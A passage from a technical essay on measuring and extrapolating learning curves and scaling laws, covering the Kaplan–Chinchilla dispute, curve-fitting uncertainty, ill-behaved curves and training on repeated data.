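Loss is also hard to compare between kinds of text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) notes that good language models often find difficult mathematics more predictable than a random blog, because mathematical writing is structured and a blogger may choose odd words for no apparent reason. A low loss on mathematics does not mean the problems are easy. The essay argues that clear scaling laws exist only for loss on held-out data from a fixed source, and that whether a lower loss brings useful skills is a separate question.

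### Returns depend on the test examples

The same additional data can be worth a lot on one test set and almost nothing on another. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 100 billion pairs of images and accompanying text from the web, then drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained models to match images with text and tested them on standard benchmarks, which mostly reflect Western content, and on photographs from many parts of the world. Some tests asked for the country or region where a photograph was taken. The error rates for their largest model were as follows:

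| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming the object | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Dollar Street, locating household photographs | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GeoDE, identifying the country | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Google Landmarks, naming the landmark | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |

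Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 billion and 100 billion pairs across the standard benchmarks, but a significant gain on the culturally diverse tests. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would have concluded that the extra 90 billion pairs were almost no help, although they lowered the error on Dollar Street by 5.4 percentage points.

Rare items are a plausible explanation, as in the memoriser model. Common objects appear often enough in 10 billion pairs, but many places and languages do not. Telugu, for example, makes up less than 0.04% of the web, so 10 billion pairs would include fewer than 4 million Telugu examples.

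The two groups of tests overlap in how much they improved. Accuracy at naming objects in GeoDE hardly rose, while the error on a standard benchmark of bird species fell from 39.1% to 36.3%. How often the training data contain what a test requires is a better guide to improvement than the label "culturally diverse". Developers can check this by plotting a separate curve for each group of users or kind of input, since an average may hide large gains for a small group.

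Every model saw 100 billion examples, so models went through the 10-billion set ten times and the 1-billion set a hundred times. The results therefore show what fresh pairs add over repeated ones when the amount of training is fixed, and do not form an ordinary learning curve. Wang and colleagues also fitted exponents, but these describe how error fell as training on one data set continued, so they are not values of b for a larger training set.

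### How a faulty design misled language modelling

A major mistake in measuring scaling laws concerned how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73. Because computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, this means data grows as computation to the power 0.27. With 100 times the computation, a developer would therefore make the model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as many tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, so each would increase about tenfold.

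They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, although both took a similar amount of computation to train. Developers who followed the 2020 law had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens in all their runs, so the losses they recorded for shorter training were too high. This made training on fewer tokens look less effective than it was.

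Two groups looked for other causes in 2024. Pearce and Song pointed to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the embeddings, the table that stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a transformer with 8 layers and a width of 512 has some 50 million parameters, and about half are embeddings. One with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has 6.6 billion, and only 3% are embeddings. Between these models, the full parameter count grows about 130-fold but the count without embeddings grows 256-fold, so leaving out the embeddings makes model size seem to increase faster than it does.

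Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then changed one factor at a time. They found that it differed from the Chinchilla result because Kaplan and colleagues had ignored the computation in the output layer, used too long a warm-up for small models, and not tuned the optimiser separately at each scale. After they corrected all three, the same experimental framework gave almost exactly the Chinchilla result.

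The warm-up shows how a fault in small-scale runs can change an exponent. With a small computing budget, a long warm-up takes up much of the run. This affects very small models least, because they can train for more steps on the same budget, so they look better than they should compared with larger models. With a large budget, the warm-up hardly matters. The estimated best model size is therefore too low at small budgets and appears to rise too fast as the budget grows.

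Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay was not the main cause, contrary to Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation. Adding decay lowered the loss at both small and large scales, whereas correcting the warm-up and tuning helped mostly at small scales. A fault that raises the loss by a similar proportion at every scale affects the slope much less than one that raises it mostly at small scales.

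The dispute returned in 2026. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) separates laws for unlimited fresh data from laws for limited data and tries to reconcile Kaplan and Chinchilla in the unlimited case. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*), she discusses parameter counting as the leading explanation in later research. The outlet also describes an essay by Diogo Almeida, who worked on large models at OpenAI at the time and calls the original result a bug, not merely a different method. In his account, every model received the same token budget, and progress slowed as the learning rate approached zero, so the models appeared to have nothing more to learn from data.

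Almeida's first-hand account emphasizes learning-rate decay, which conflicts with Porian and colleagues' experiments. Their evidence is stronger because they changed the factors separately. Almeida's account is still a useful warning that a loss that levels off at the end of a schedule does not show that more data would be useless.

Outsiders often cannot check for such faults. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the results. A straight line on logarithmic axes does not rule out these faults either, because a fault that changes steadily with scale can produce an equally straight line with the wrong slope.

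### Curves that rise

More data can make a classifier worse, even when its error is averaged over many draws of the training data. Yan and colleagues measured learning curves on 72 carefully selected data sets, mostly tables of the kind businesses use. They called a curve ill-behaved if the error rose significantly between any two training set sizes, or if the curve bulged upward instead of showing steadily diminishing returns. About 14% of the curves were ill-behaved, compared with 8% in an earlier database that used different data sets and a quarter as many training set sizes.

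| Classifier | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

The statistical test could wrongly flag up to 5% of well-behaved curves, so the figures for trees give little cause for concern. Yan and colleagues also used default settings without tuning. Rescaling the inputs to a common scale removed most of the neural networks' problems, though it did not help most other classifiers. The 14% is therefore a reason for caution about untuned classifiers on small tables, but a carefully tuned network may do much better.

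In some of these curves, the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, trace the peak to a model becoming unstable when the number of examples roughly matches its capacity. For a linear classifier fitted by least squares, this happens when the number of examples, n, is close to the number of inputs, d. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the usual method picks the smallest. Near n = d, only one set fits everything, including the noise, and its weights can be very large. With many more examples, the noise averages out.

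Researchers call the same pattern in deep networks sample-wise double descent. It can mislead forecasters because error falls unusually fast just after the peak, so a curve fitted to that stretch has too high an exponent. Training-set sizes spaced by a factor of two or more can miss the peak. Developers can add sizes near n = d and check whether stronger regularisation removes the peak.

In other cases the error rises and never recovers, which Loog and Viering call dipping. Dipping requires a model that cannot represent the data correctly and a training loss that differs from the error measure being plotted. Suppose half of all inputs are at x = 0 and belong to class −1. Another 49% are at x = 1 and 1% are at x = 100, and all of these belong to class +1. A classifier fits a straight line to the labels by least squares and predicts class +1 wherever the line is above zero.

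Ten random examples usually include none at x = 100. The line then crosses zero at x = 0.5, and the classifier makes no mistakes. Averaged over all draws of ten, its error is about 5%. With unlimited data, the distant points move the crossing to x = 1.49, so every input at x = 1 gets the wrong class and the error is 49%. The squared loss, which the classifier was trained to minimize, is about 390 for a typical fit to ten examples and falls to 0.98 with unlimited data. Since collecting more examples will not reduce the error rate, the developer has to change the model or the training loss and then measure the curve again.

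## Fitting the curve and stating the uncertainty

Once a developer has measured the error at several training set sizes, fitting a formula takes a few lines of code, but judging how far to trust the result is harder because quite different curves can fit the same points.

### Choosing a digit classifier in 1993

In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories had too many designs for classifiers of handwritten digits to train them all on their full database. Training every design on 10,000 examples and keeping the best was risky because, as Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) pointed out in *Learning Curves*, the ranking may change as the training set grows. Mohr and van Rijn (2021), in *Fast and Informative Model Selection using Learning Curve Cross-Validation*, found such a change on a data set of phishing websites. One kind of tree-based classifier was the worst of those they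 compared with 1,000 examples or fewer, and the best with 10,000.

Cortes and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each design, using the error on the training set as well as the test error. Training error usually rises with n, because a larger set is harder to memorise, and they assumed that both errors approach the same floor at the same rate:

test error = c + a·n^(−b)

training error = c − a·n^(−b)

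The test and training errors sum to 2c at every n, which gives the floor directly. Their difference is 2a·n^(−b), which is a straight line with slope −b on logarithmic axes. For a linear classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, measurements on up to 2,560 examples predicted the rest of the curve well.

They then used the method for a real decision. A modified version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, would need three weeks to train on all 60,000 digits. From three smaller training sets, they predicted that its test error would be less than half that of the original LeNet. After the full training, the measured error agreed closely with the prediction. The extrapolation factor was at most five, because they had already trained the network on 12,000 digits.

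Adding the training and test errors no longer works for many modern networks, because their training error is zero at every n and the sum is just the test error. Most forecasters now fit the test error alone. *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law* (Frey and Fisher, 1999) took this approach to estimate how much data a decision tree would need to reach an acceptable error rate.

### Which formula to fit

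Fitting a formula with three parameters requires error measurements at at least three training set sizes, and testing the fit requires at least one more. Both steps require more sizes when the measurements are noisy.

| Formula for the error | Numbers to fit | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, p − q·log n | 2 | Simple, and adequate over a short range | Eventually predicts an error below zero |
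| Power law without a floor, a·n^(−b) | 2 | Stable with few points | Too optimistic if there is a floor |
| Power law with a floor, c + a·n^(−b) | 3 | Allows for error that data cannot remove | c and b are hard to separate |
| Piecewise power law | 4 | Follows the bend at small n | The location of the bend is hard to estimate |
| Broken power law with one break and a floor | 6 | Can follow plateaus and changes of slope | Needs more sizes than most developers measure |

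On logarithmic axes, a piecewise power law is curved for small training sets and straight for larger ones. A broken power law smoothly joins several straight segments. Each break adds three parameters, for its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. A broken power law can describe a complicated curve that has already been measured, but it cannot locate a break beyond the largest measured size.

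Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, compared formulas by how well they predicted the error at training-set sizes left out of the fit. They trained 16 versions of an image classifier on 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 photographs per class, then predicted the error at each size from the other four. Predictions from the power law with a floor were off by 1.04 percentage points on average. Fixing b at 1/2 raised that average to 1.42 points. Adding a fourth adjustable number instead improved the fit slightly but raised the average from 1.04 to 1.30 points.

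Hoiem and colleagues also gave less weight to errors measured on small training sets, because these vary more from draw to draw. With this weighting, their prediction of the error at 400 photographs per class was off by 0.85 points instead of 1.26. These results support the power law with a floor as the default, but they do not test a long extrapolation, because the largest training set was only twice the size of the next largest.

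### A worked fit

Suppose a developer measures the following errors. The figures are invented and come from the formula error(n) = 0.05 + 2·n^(−0.35), so the right forecast is known.

| Training examples | Error | Local slope from the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.8% | |
| 2,000 | 19.0% | 0.27 |
| 4,000 | 16.0% | 0.25 |
| 8,000 | 13.6% | 0.23 |
| 16,000 | 11.8% | 0.21 |

A straight line on logarithmic axes has an exponent of about 0.24 and seems to fit very well. It accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the logarithm of the error and is off by at most 0.3 percentage points. At 1.6 million examples, an extrapolation factor of 100, it predicts an error of 3.9%. But the formula that generated the data gives 6.3%, and under that formula the error never falls below 5%, however much data is added.

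The warning sign is the local slope, which falls steadily from 0.27 to 0.21 (calculated before rounding the errors), as it does when there is a floor. The measured errors also miss the line systematically, lying above it at both ends and below it in the middle. A logarithmic formula fits even worse. It requires the error to fall by the same amount at every doubling, but the drops here shrink from 3.8 points to 1.8. The best logarithmic fit also reaches zero error at about 270,000 examples.

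Noise could hide the warning, because the slope declines by only 0.06 in total. With 10,000 test examples, each measured error is uncertain by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and each local slope by 0.04 to 0.05 if the errors are independent. Testing all five classifiers on the same examples cancels part of this noise, but a developer with a small test set could easily miss the trend.

### Why the floor and the exponent are hard to separate

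With three sizes, each double the one before, simple arithmetic gives the exponent and the floor. Let D be the drop in error at the first doubling and E the drop at the second. Then

2^b = D/E

c = first error − D²/(D − E)

Across the first three invented points, the error falls by D = 3.8 and then E = 3.0 percentage points, which gives b = 0.34 and a floor c of 4.75%, close to the true values. The estimate of c is sensitive to noise because it depends on D − E, which is small. If noise raises the third error from 16.0% to 16.3%, c rises to 9.7% and b to 0.49. If noise lowers it to 15.7%, c is −6%, which is impossible for an error rate.

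More points reduce the problem but do not remove it. The next table shows the best straight line through the logarithm of the error above the floor for each of four fixed floor values, using all five unrounded points.

| Assumed floor c | Best exponent b | Largest miss on the five points | Forecast for 1.6 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24 | 0.28 points | 3.9% |
| 3% | 0.30 | 0.15 points | 5.2% |
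| 5% | 0.35 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 7% | 0.43 | 0.25 points | 7.7% |

All four curves have nearly the same height and the same slope, about 0.24, in the middle of the measured range. A higher floor leaves less reducible error, and a higher exponent makes that error fall faster. The two changes almost cancel within the measured range, but not outside it.

Hoiem and colleagues found the same instability in real measurements. They repeatedly fitted a curve to four noisy points for one image classifier. The estimated floor varied widely, while the error and the steepness of the curve near the largest size stayed stable. They therefore recommend reporting the error at the full training set size together with a measure of steepness, which they call data-reliance. It equals twice the local slope times the error. With k times the data, the approximate forecast is

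error(k·n) ≈ error(n) − (1 − 1/√k)·data-reliance

For the invented classifier at 16,000 examples, data-reliance is about 2 × 0.21 × 11.8, or 5.0 points. Quadrupling the data should lower the error by half of that, to 9.3%, and the generating formula gives 9.2%. A short extrapolation can therefore be accurate even when the floor is unknown. At 100 times the data, the shortcut gives 7.3%, which is one point too high.

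### The refit of Chinchilla

The same trade-off affected the best-known scaling law for language models. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula relating loss to model size and data in their Chinchilla experiments. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses and fitted the formula to the other 240.

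| Quantity | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor c | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Data exponent b | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Data coefficient a | 411 | 2,085 |
| Best ratio of tokens to parameters, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit has both a higher floor and a higher exponent. For a model of fixed size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, the original formula predicts that ten times the data would lower the loss by 0.068, about 60% more than the 0.043 predicted by the refit.

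Two mistakes explain the poor original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of adding them, and the scale of the result made their optimiser stop before finding the best values. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. Their paper also rounded the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The early stopping also made the fit look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which refits the formula to many random resamples of the data. Their optimiser barely moved from its starting values in each refit, so the results were almost identical. They reported that the best model size grows as computation raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs,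 but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues ran their own bootstrap with 4,000 resamples and got an 80% interval about 50 times as wide.

The reconstructed losses are accurate only to about 0.01 and cover only part of the original experiments. Still, the refit agrees with the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used, and with the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that they chose for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice on dividing computation between model size and data holds up. That advice depends on the balance between the two terms, which the data determine better than they determine the floor or the return on more data alone.

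### Good fits that disagree

Even a perfect optimiser returns only one curve, and others may fit almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed a way to find the full range of such curves. They rewrite the formula so that raising any of its adjustable numbers can only raise the predicted loss at every measured size. They then divide the possible values into boxes:

1. The lowest and highest corners of a box give the lowest and highest losses that any curve in it can predict at each size.
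2. If a measured loss lies outside that range, the gap is an error that every curve in the box must make.
3. A box is discarded if these unavoidable errors make it worse than the best curve found so far. The search splits the remaining boxes and repeats the test.

On artificial data, two curves had fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible, but at 300 times the measured range they differed by a factor of 75 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. On four published sets of language model runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146.

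These factors partly reflect poor optimisation, because the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. The corresponding differences in loss are less alarming, since a small improvement takes a great deal of computation when the curve is nearly flat. The range is not a confidence interval, because Mlodozeniec and Frei do not estimate how probable each curve is. They also take the measured losses as given, although another random seed would have produced slightly different ones. Their results do show that a close fit cannot justify a single number at an extrapolation factor of 300.

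### Checks before a forecast

A developer can test a formula by leaving the largest training sets out of the fit and predicting their error. In the invented example, a straight line through the first three points predicts 11.2% error at 16,000 examples, but the measured error is 11.8%, so the line already underestimates the error at an extrapolation factor of four. Leaving out random points would be a much weaker test, because most of them have measured neighbours on both sides. After the test, the developer should refit the chosen formula to all the points, since the largest sizes are the most informative for the forecast.

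A bootstrap then estimates how much noise affects the forecast. If there are several training runs at each size, the developer randomly samples from each size's runs with replacement and refits the curve. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the forecasts form an interval. Resampling the test examples as well captures the noise from a small test set. Resampling the five average errors in the example would not work, because many resamples would contain fewer than three different sizes.

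Such an interval assumes that the formula is right. Suppose each invented error has independent noise of 0.3 points. A standard approximation then gives these 95% intervals for the error at 1.6 million examples, when the true value is 6.3%:

| Formula and data | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| No floor, five sizes up to 16,000 | 3.4% to 4.3% |
| With a floor, five sizes up to 16,000 | about 3% to 10% |
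| With a floor, seven sizes up to 64,000 | 5.0% to 7.7% |

The formula without a floor gives the narrowest interval, but that interval misses the true value. A forecaster should therefore fit several plausible formulas and report the range of their forecasts, including the noise in each. Hoiem and colleagues hold the exponent b fixed when calculating their confidence bands, so the bands leave out the uncertainty in b, which matters most in a long extrapolation.

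The last row shows that two more doublings of the training set narrow the interval by more than half. To halve it by repetition alone, the developer would have to repeat every measurement four times, with a fresh test set each time. If larger runs are impossible, exponents measured for similar classifiers can help rule out extreme fits, but they may not apply to the developer's classifier.

No accepted rule limits the extrapolation factor, and Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can cover. Among the papers in their survey that reported how many points they used, the number ranged from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Only 28 of the 51 papers described how they had fitted the curve. A reasonable limit is the point at which the range of forecasts becomes too wide to support the decision. In the example, a forecast of 3% to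 10% error might be enough to approve another 50,000 examples but not 1.6 million.

### Forecasting how much data to collect

Developers often need to estimate the training set size that would reach a target error. This is harder than forecasting the error at a given size, because where the curve is shallow, a small mistake in the error becomes a large mistake in n. For a target of 8%, the straight line in the invented example gives about 76,000 examples, while the generating formula gives 163,000. For a target of 5%, the line gives about 540,000, although no amount of data would reach that target.

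*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood et al., 2022) compared four formulas (power law, logarithmic, arctangent and algebraic) for predicting accuracy and the amount of data needed in computer vision.

To improve the estimates, they apply a correction factor and collect the data in several rounds, refitting the curve after each. If an estimate is too low, the developer can collect the missing data in the next round. Collecting in rounds does not help if the first estimate is far too high, because the developer has already paid for the surplus data.

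Estimates that are too high are common when the first measurements use very few examples. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, adapted pretrained image networks to new tasks and measured the error with only one to five images per class on most data sets. Error falls slowly at first in this range, so they developed the piecewise power law to follow the bend:

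log error = p + q·log n + r·(log n)²  up to a switching point

log error = s + t·log n  beyond it

Requiring the two parts to meet smoothly determines s and t, which leaves four numbers to fit. Five noisy points are not enough to locate the switching point well, so a separate program predicts it from the learning curves of other data sets.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on 16 classification data sets, extrapolating to between 10% and 100% of the full data. Accuracy predictions were off by an average of 9.2 percentage points with the ordinary power law and 5.8 with the piecewise one. With the best possible switching point, the piecewise error would have been 3.8 points. The piecewise version did better on 12 of the 16 data sets, but it was still off by 17 points or more on two collections of cars and aircraft, so the better formula could not make up for the lack of larger training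 sets.

In one example, the power law called for 12 times as much data as the target required, while the piecewise formula called for 1.9 times as much. Jain and colleagues then limited the extrapolation by capping each round of collection at the largest size for which the forecast's estimated uncertainty stayed below a threshold. With this limit, the developer would reach the target in two rounds with 1.2 times the necessary data. Across the classification data sets, the complete method reduced overestimation by 76% compared with the power law.

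### When a bound is enough

Some decisions do not need a full forecast. Mohr and van Rijn wanted to choose the best of 200 machine learning programs without training each one on all the data. They assumed that each learning curve has diminishing returns, so the error cannot fall faster per example than it did between the last two training set sizes tested. Extending that last segment as a straight line on ordinary axes therefore gives the lowest error the program could reach with all the data. If that error is worse than the best result so far, they discarded the program.

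In the invented example, the last 8,000 examples lowered the error by 1.8 points. Another 16,000 can lower it by at most 3.6 points, so the error at 32,000 examples is at least 8.2%. A competitor with an error of 8% at that size must be better. The bound is loose, since the generating formula gives 10.3%, but it requires no estimate of c or b. At larger sizes, the bound soon falls below zero and becomes useless.

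To allow for noise, Mohr and van Rijn draw the line from the top of one confidence interval to the bottom of the next, which makes the bound more conservative. They use a fitted power law only to decide when to skip the intermediate sizes and train on the full data, so a wrong fit mostly wastes computing time and cannot by itself eliminate a good program.

They compared the method with ordinary cross-validation, on 67 data sets. Cross-validation trains every candidate several times on most of the data. In about 90% of cases, the method chose a program whose error was within 1.5 percentage points of the error of cross-validation's choice. The method took 4 hours on average, compared with 5.5 for five-fold cross-validation, and 4.5 hours compared with about 7 for ten-fold. The assumption of diminishing returns can fail, as it did for some of the badly behaved curves that Yan and colleagues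 measured, but in this comparison it rarely led to a much worse choice.

### Accuracy for language models

In the broadest test of fitted scaling laws, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) fitted more than 1,000 laws to 485 language models from more than 40 families. For each family, the study fitted the joint formula for model size and data to all but the models with the most parameters, then compared those models' predicted loss with their measured loss.

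The best scaling-law forecasts typically missed by about 4%. A much smaller miss would be hard to achieve, because retraining the same model with a different random seed can change the loss by up to 3.5%. By comparison, assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average miss of 18%. In one family, the scaling laws remained reliable for a model 34 times larger than those used in the fit.

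A 4% error is large for someone deciding whether to collect more data. In one experiment that Choshen and colleagues cite, doubling the training tokens lowered the loss of a 400-million-parameter model by about 4%, so a forecast with a typical error could fail to show whether doubling the data was worthwhile. Comparing two forecasts from the same fit may be more accurate, because some of the error cancels, but Choshen and colleagues did not test this. They mainly tested forecasts for larger models rather than for larger training sets alone.

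Their advice on which runs to include is more practical. Five models are usually enough for a reasonable fit, and several small models can be better than a single large one because one unlucky run can distort the curve. Including losses recorded partway through training improved the forecasts, even though those losses are somewhat too high because the learning-rate schedule is unfinished. Losses from the very beginning of training made the forecasts worse, and leaving out the first 10 billion tokens reduced the forecast error for some model families from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.

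Some of the remaining error may come from the formula itself. The usual one adds separate terms for model size and data, while *Skaling* (2026) tests a version that couples them:

loss = c + (A·N^(−α) + a·n^(−b))^g

The extra exponent g lets the benefit of more data depend on model size. On the Farseer language models, both formulas fitted well, explaining 99.5% and 99.8% of the variation in loss, but the coupled formula's error was less than half the usual formula's in extrapolations to more data. When the fit used only an L-shaped subset of the runs, the coupled formula's error on the most distant models was about a sixth of the usual formula's.

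## When new data are repeated, filtered or synthetic

A fitted learning curve assumes that every new example is a fresh random draw from the source that supplied the old ones. This is true when a developer measures the curve on random subsets of one data set, but it often fails at larger sizes, where the extra examples may be repeats of old ones, a selected part of a larger pool, or text that another model wrote. The problem is most pressing for language models. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% and the computation spent on training grows fourfold.

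### Reading the same text again

Developers who run short of text usually train on what they have more than once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the scaling law to this by replacing the number of tokens with an effective number. For u unique tokens and R passes over them, it is

n_eff = u·[1 + r*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/r*))]

The constant r* sets how quickly repeated data lose value. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted a value of 7.75 to their own models. At that value, four passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over 3.5 times as much unique data, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over 7.6 times as much. The limit is 8.75 times, however many passes are made.

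In this formula, another pass over the data may not lower the loss, but it can never raise it. In practice, a network trained on the same text too many times memorises it, and its loss on new text rises. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of their fit.

Lovelace and colleagues instead count every repeated token as fresh and add a penalty for overfitting:

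loss = c + A·N^(−α) + a·(R·u)^(−b) + P·(R − 1)·N/u

The only new constant is P. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, because a large network memorises a small corpus more easily. A fuller version of the penalty, P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/u^γ)^κ, has four fitted constants. One of them, δ, is about 1.7, so each extra pass increases the penalty by more than the one before.

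The models had 15 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. Among the runs with more than one pass, the effective-data formula explained 58% of the variation in loss, the one-constant penalty 95% and the four-constant penalty 99%.

The table gives the loss predicted from their constants for a model with 250 million parameters after increasing numbers of passes over the same 200 million unique tokens. The last column converts the loss predicted with the four-constant penalty into the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one pass.

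| Passes | Loss if every token were fresh | Effective-data formula | Four-constant penalty | Equivalent fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 1 times |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.6 times |
| 8 | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 4.9 times |
| 16 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 3.41 | 2.7 times |

Training for four passes over the same text is almost as good as training once on four times as much text. The loss is lowest after about eight passes, and after 16 the model is worse than it was after four. A developer who measured up to four passes and extended the ordinary curve would predict a loss of 2.92 after 16 passes, but the actual loss is 3.41.

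Stronger weight decay delays the rise. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay to ten times the usual value, the constant P in the simple formula fell by about 70%. With the constants they fitted for that setting, the formula gives a loss of 3.18 after 16 passes.

They also tested whether the penalty leads to better decisions. They used each formula to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, then trained the three models. The Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes, and that model reached a perplexity of 20.4. The effective-data formula gave 950 million parameters and 7 passes, with a perplexity of 19.3. The formula with the penalty gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, with a perplexity of 17.7, although that model was about twice as large as any used to fit the formula.

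### A formula for other classifiers

An added penalty has no upper limit, so for a large network and a tiny data set it can predict a loss far worse than guessing. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, avoid this with a formula that applies to classifiers in general:

loss = c + (L₀ − c)·h/(1 + h)

h = A·N^(−α) + B·T^(−β) + C·N^γ·u^(−b)

L₀ is the loss from guessing, and T is the total number of examples processed, including repeats. The three terms of h correspond to too small a model, too little training and too few distinct examples. When h is small, the loss is close to c + (L₀ − c)·h, which resembles the ordinary formula. As h grows, the loss approaches L₀ but never exceeds it.

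With more passes, T grows and the loss levels off at a value that depends on the amount of unique data and the model size. The loss does not rise again because Bryant and Liu record the lowest loss reached during training. Their formula therefore gives the loss for a developer who stops training before the loss starts to rise, while the formula from Lovelace and colleagues gives the loss at the end of the run.

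To test extrapolation, they left out the runs with the most unique data and predicted their loss from the rest. The typical errors were approximately as follows:

| Models and data | Chinchilla formula | Effective-data formula | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Language models on short stories | 6% | 6% | 6% |
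| Muennighoff and colleagues' language models | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| Farseer language models, one pass | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The new formula was the most accurate in most of these tests, but in the first three rows the largest data set was only two to five times the size of the next largest. In a separate test on the short-story runs that used the most compute, its error was 18%, compared with 8% for the effective-data formula.

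### What one repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeats without relying on a fitted formula. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), they trained each model size once on fresh data in several amounts, then looked up how much fresh data would match each repeated run. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. This would make sense if training time limits the loss more than data does, but the value fell with further passes. On average, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones after about

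2.7·(tokens processed per parameter)^0.24

passes. That comes to four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

Their experiments also explain why studies disagree about whether large models tolerate less repetition. With a fixed corpus of 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed at about 4 for every size. A developer who moves to a larger model therefore needs more text to keep the same number of passes.

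The order of the repeats matters too. Reading each part of the corpus several times in a row, instead of repeating the whole corpus, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Code tolerated repetition less well than books. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their limits on repetition may be too strict for models with stronger regularisation.

Repetition can also be accidental, because removing every duplicate from a large corpus is difficult. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied how often each one appeared. A model with 344 million parameters did worst when each repeated document appeared roughly 100 to 150 times, performing no better than one trained on clean data with two thirds of the computation. Repeating more documents a few times each, or very few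 documents thousands of times, did less damage. The loss rose by only a few per cent, but loss falls slowly as computation increases, so a small rise corresponds to a large amount of computation. The figure of two thirds is approximate because it depends on a curve fitted to only six runs.

### Learning more from a fixed corpus

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. After they tuned the model size and number of passes, the usual recipe reached a loss of 3.75. They then also tuned weight decay, and the best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss kept falling as models got larger, and a fitted curve levelled off at 3.43.

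Combining several models worked better than enlarging one. Kim and colleagues trained copies of a model that differed only in random starting weights and data order, then averaged their scores for each token. The predicted limit on the loss was 3.34 as the number of 300-million-parameter copies grew, and 3.17 as both the number and size of the copies grew. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the lower figure.

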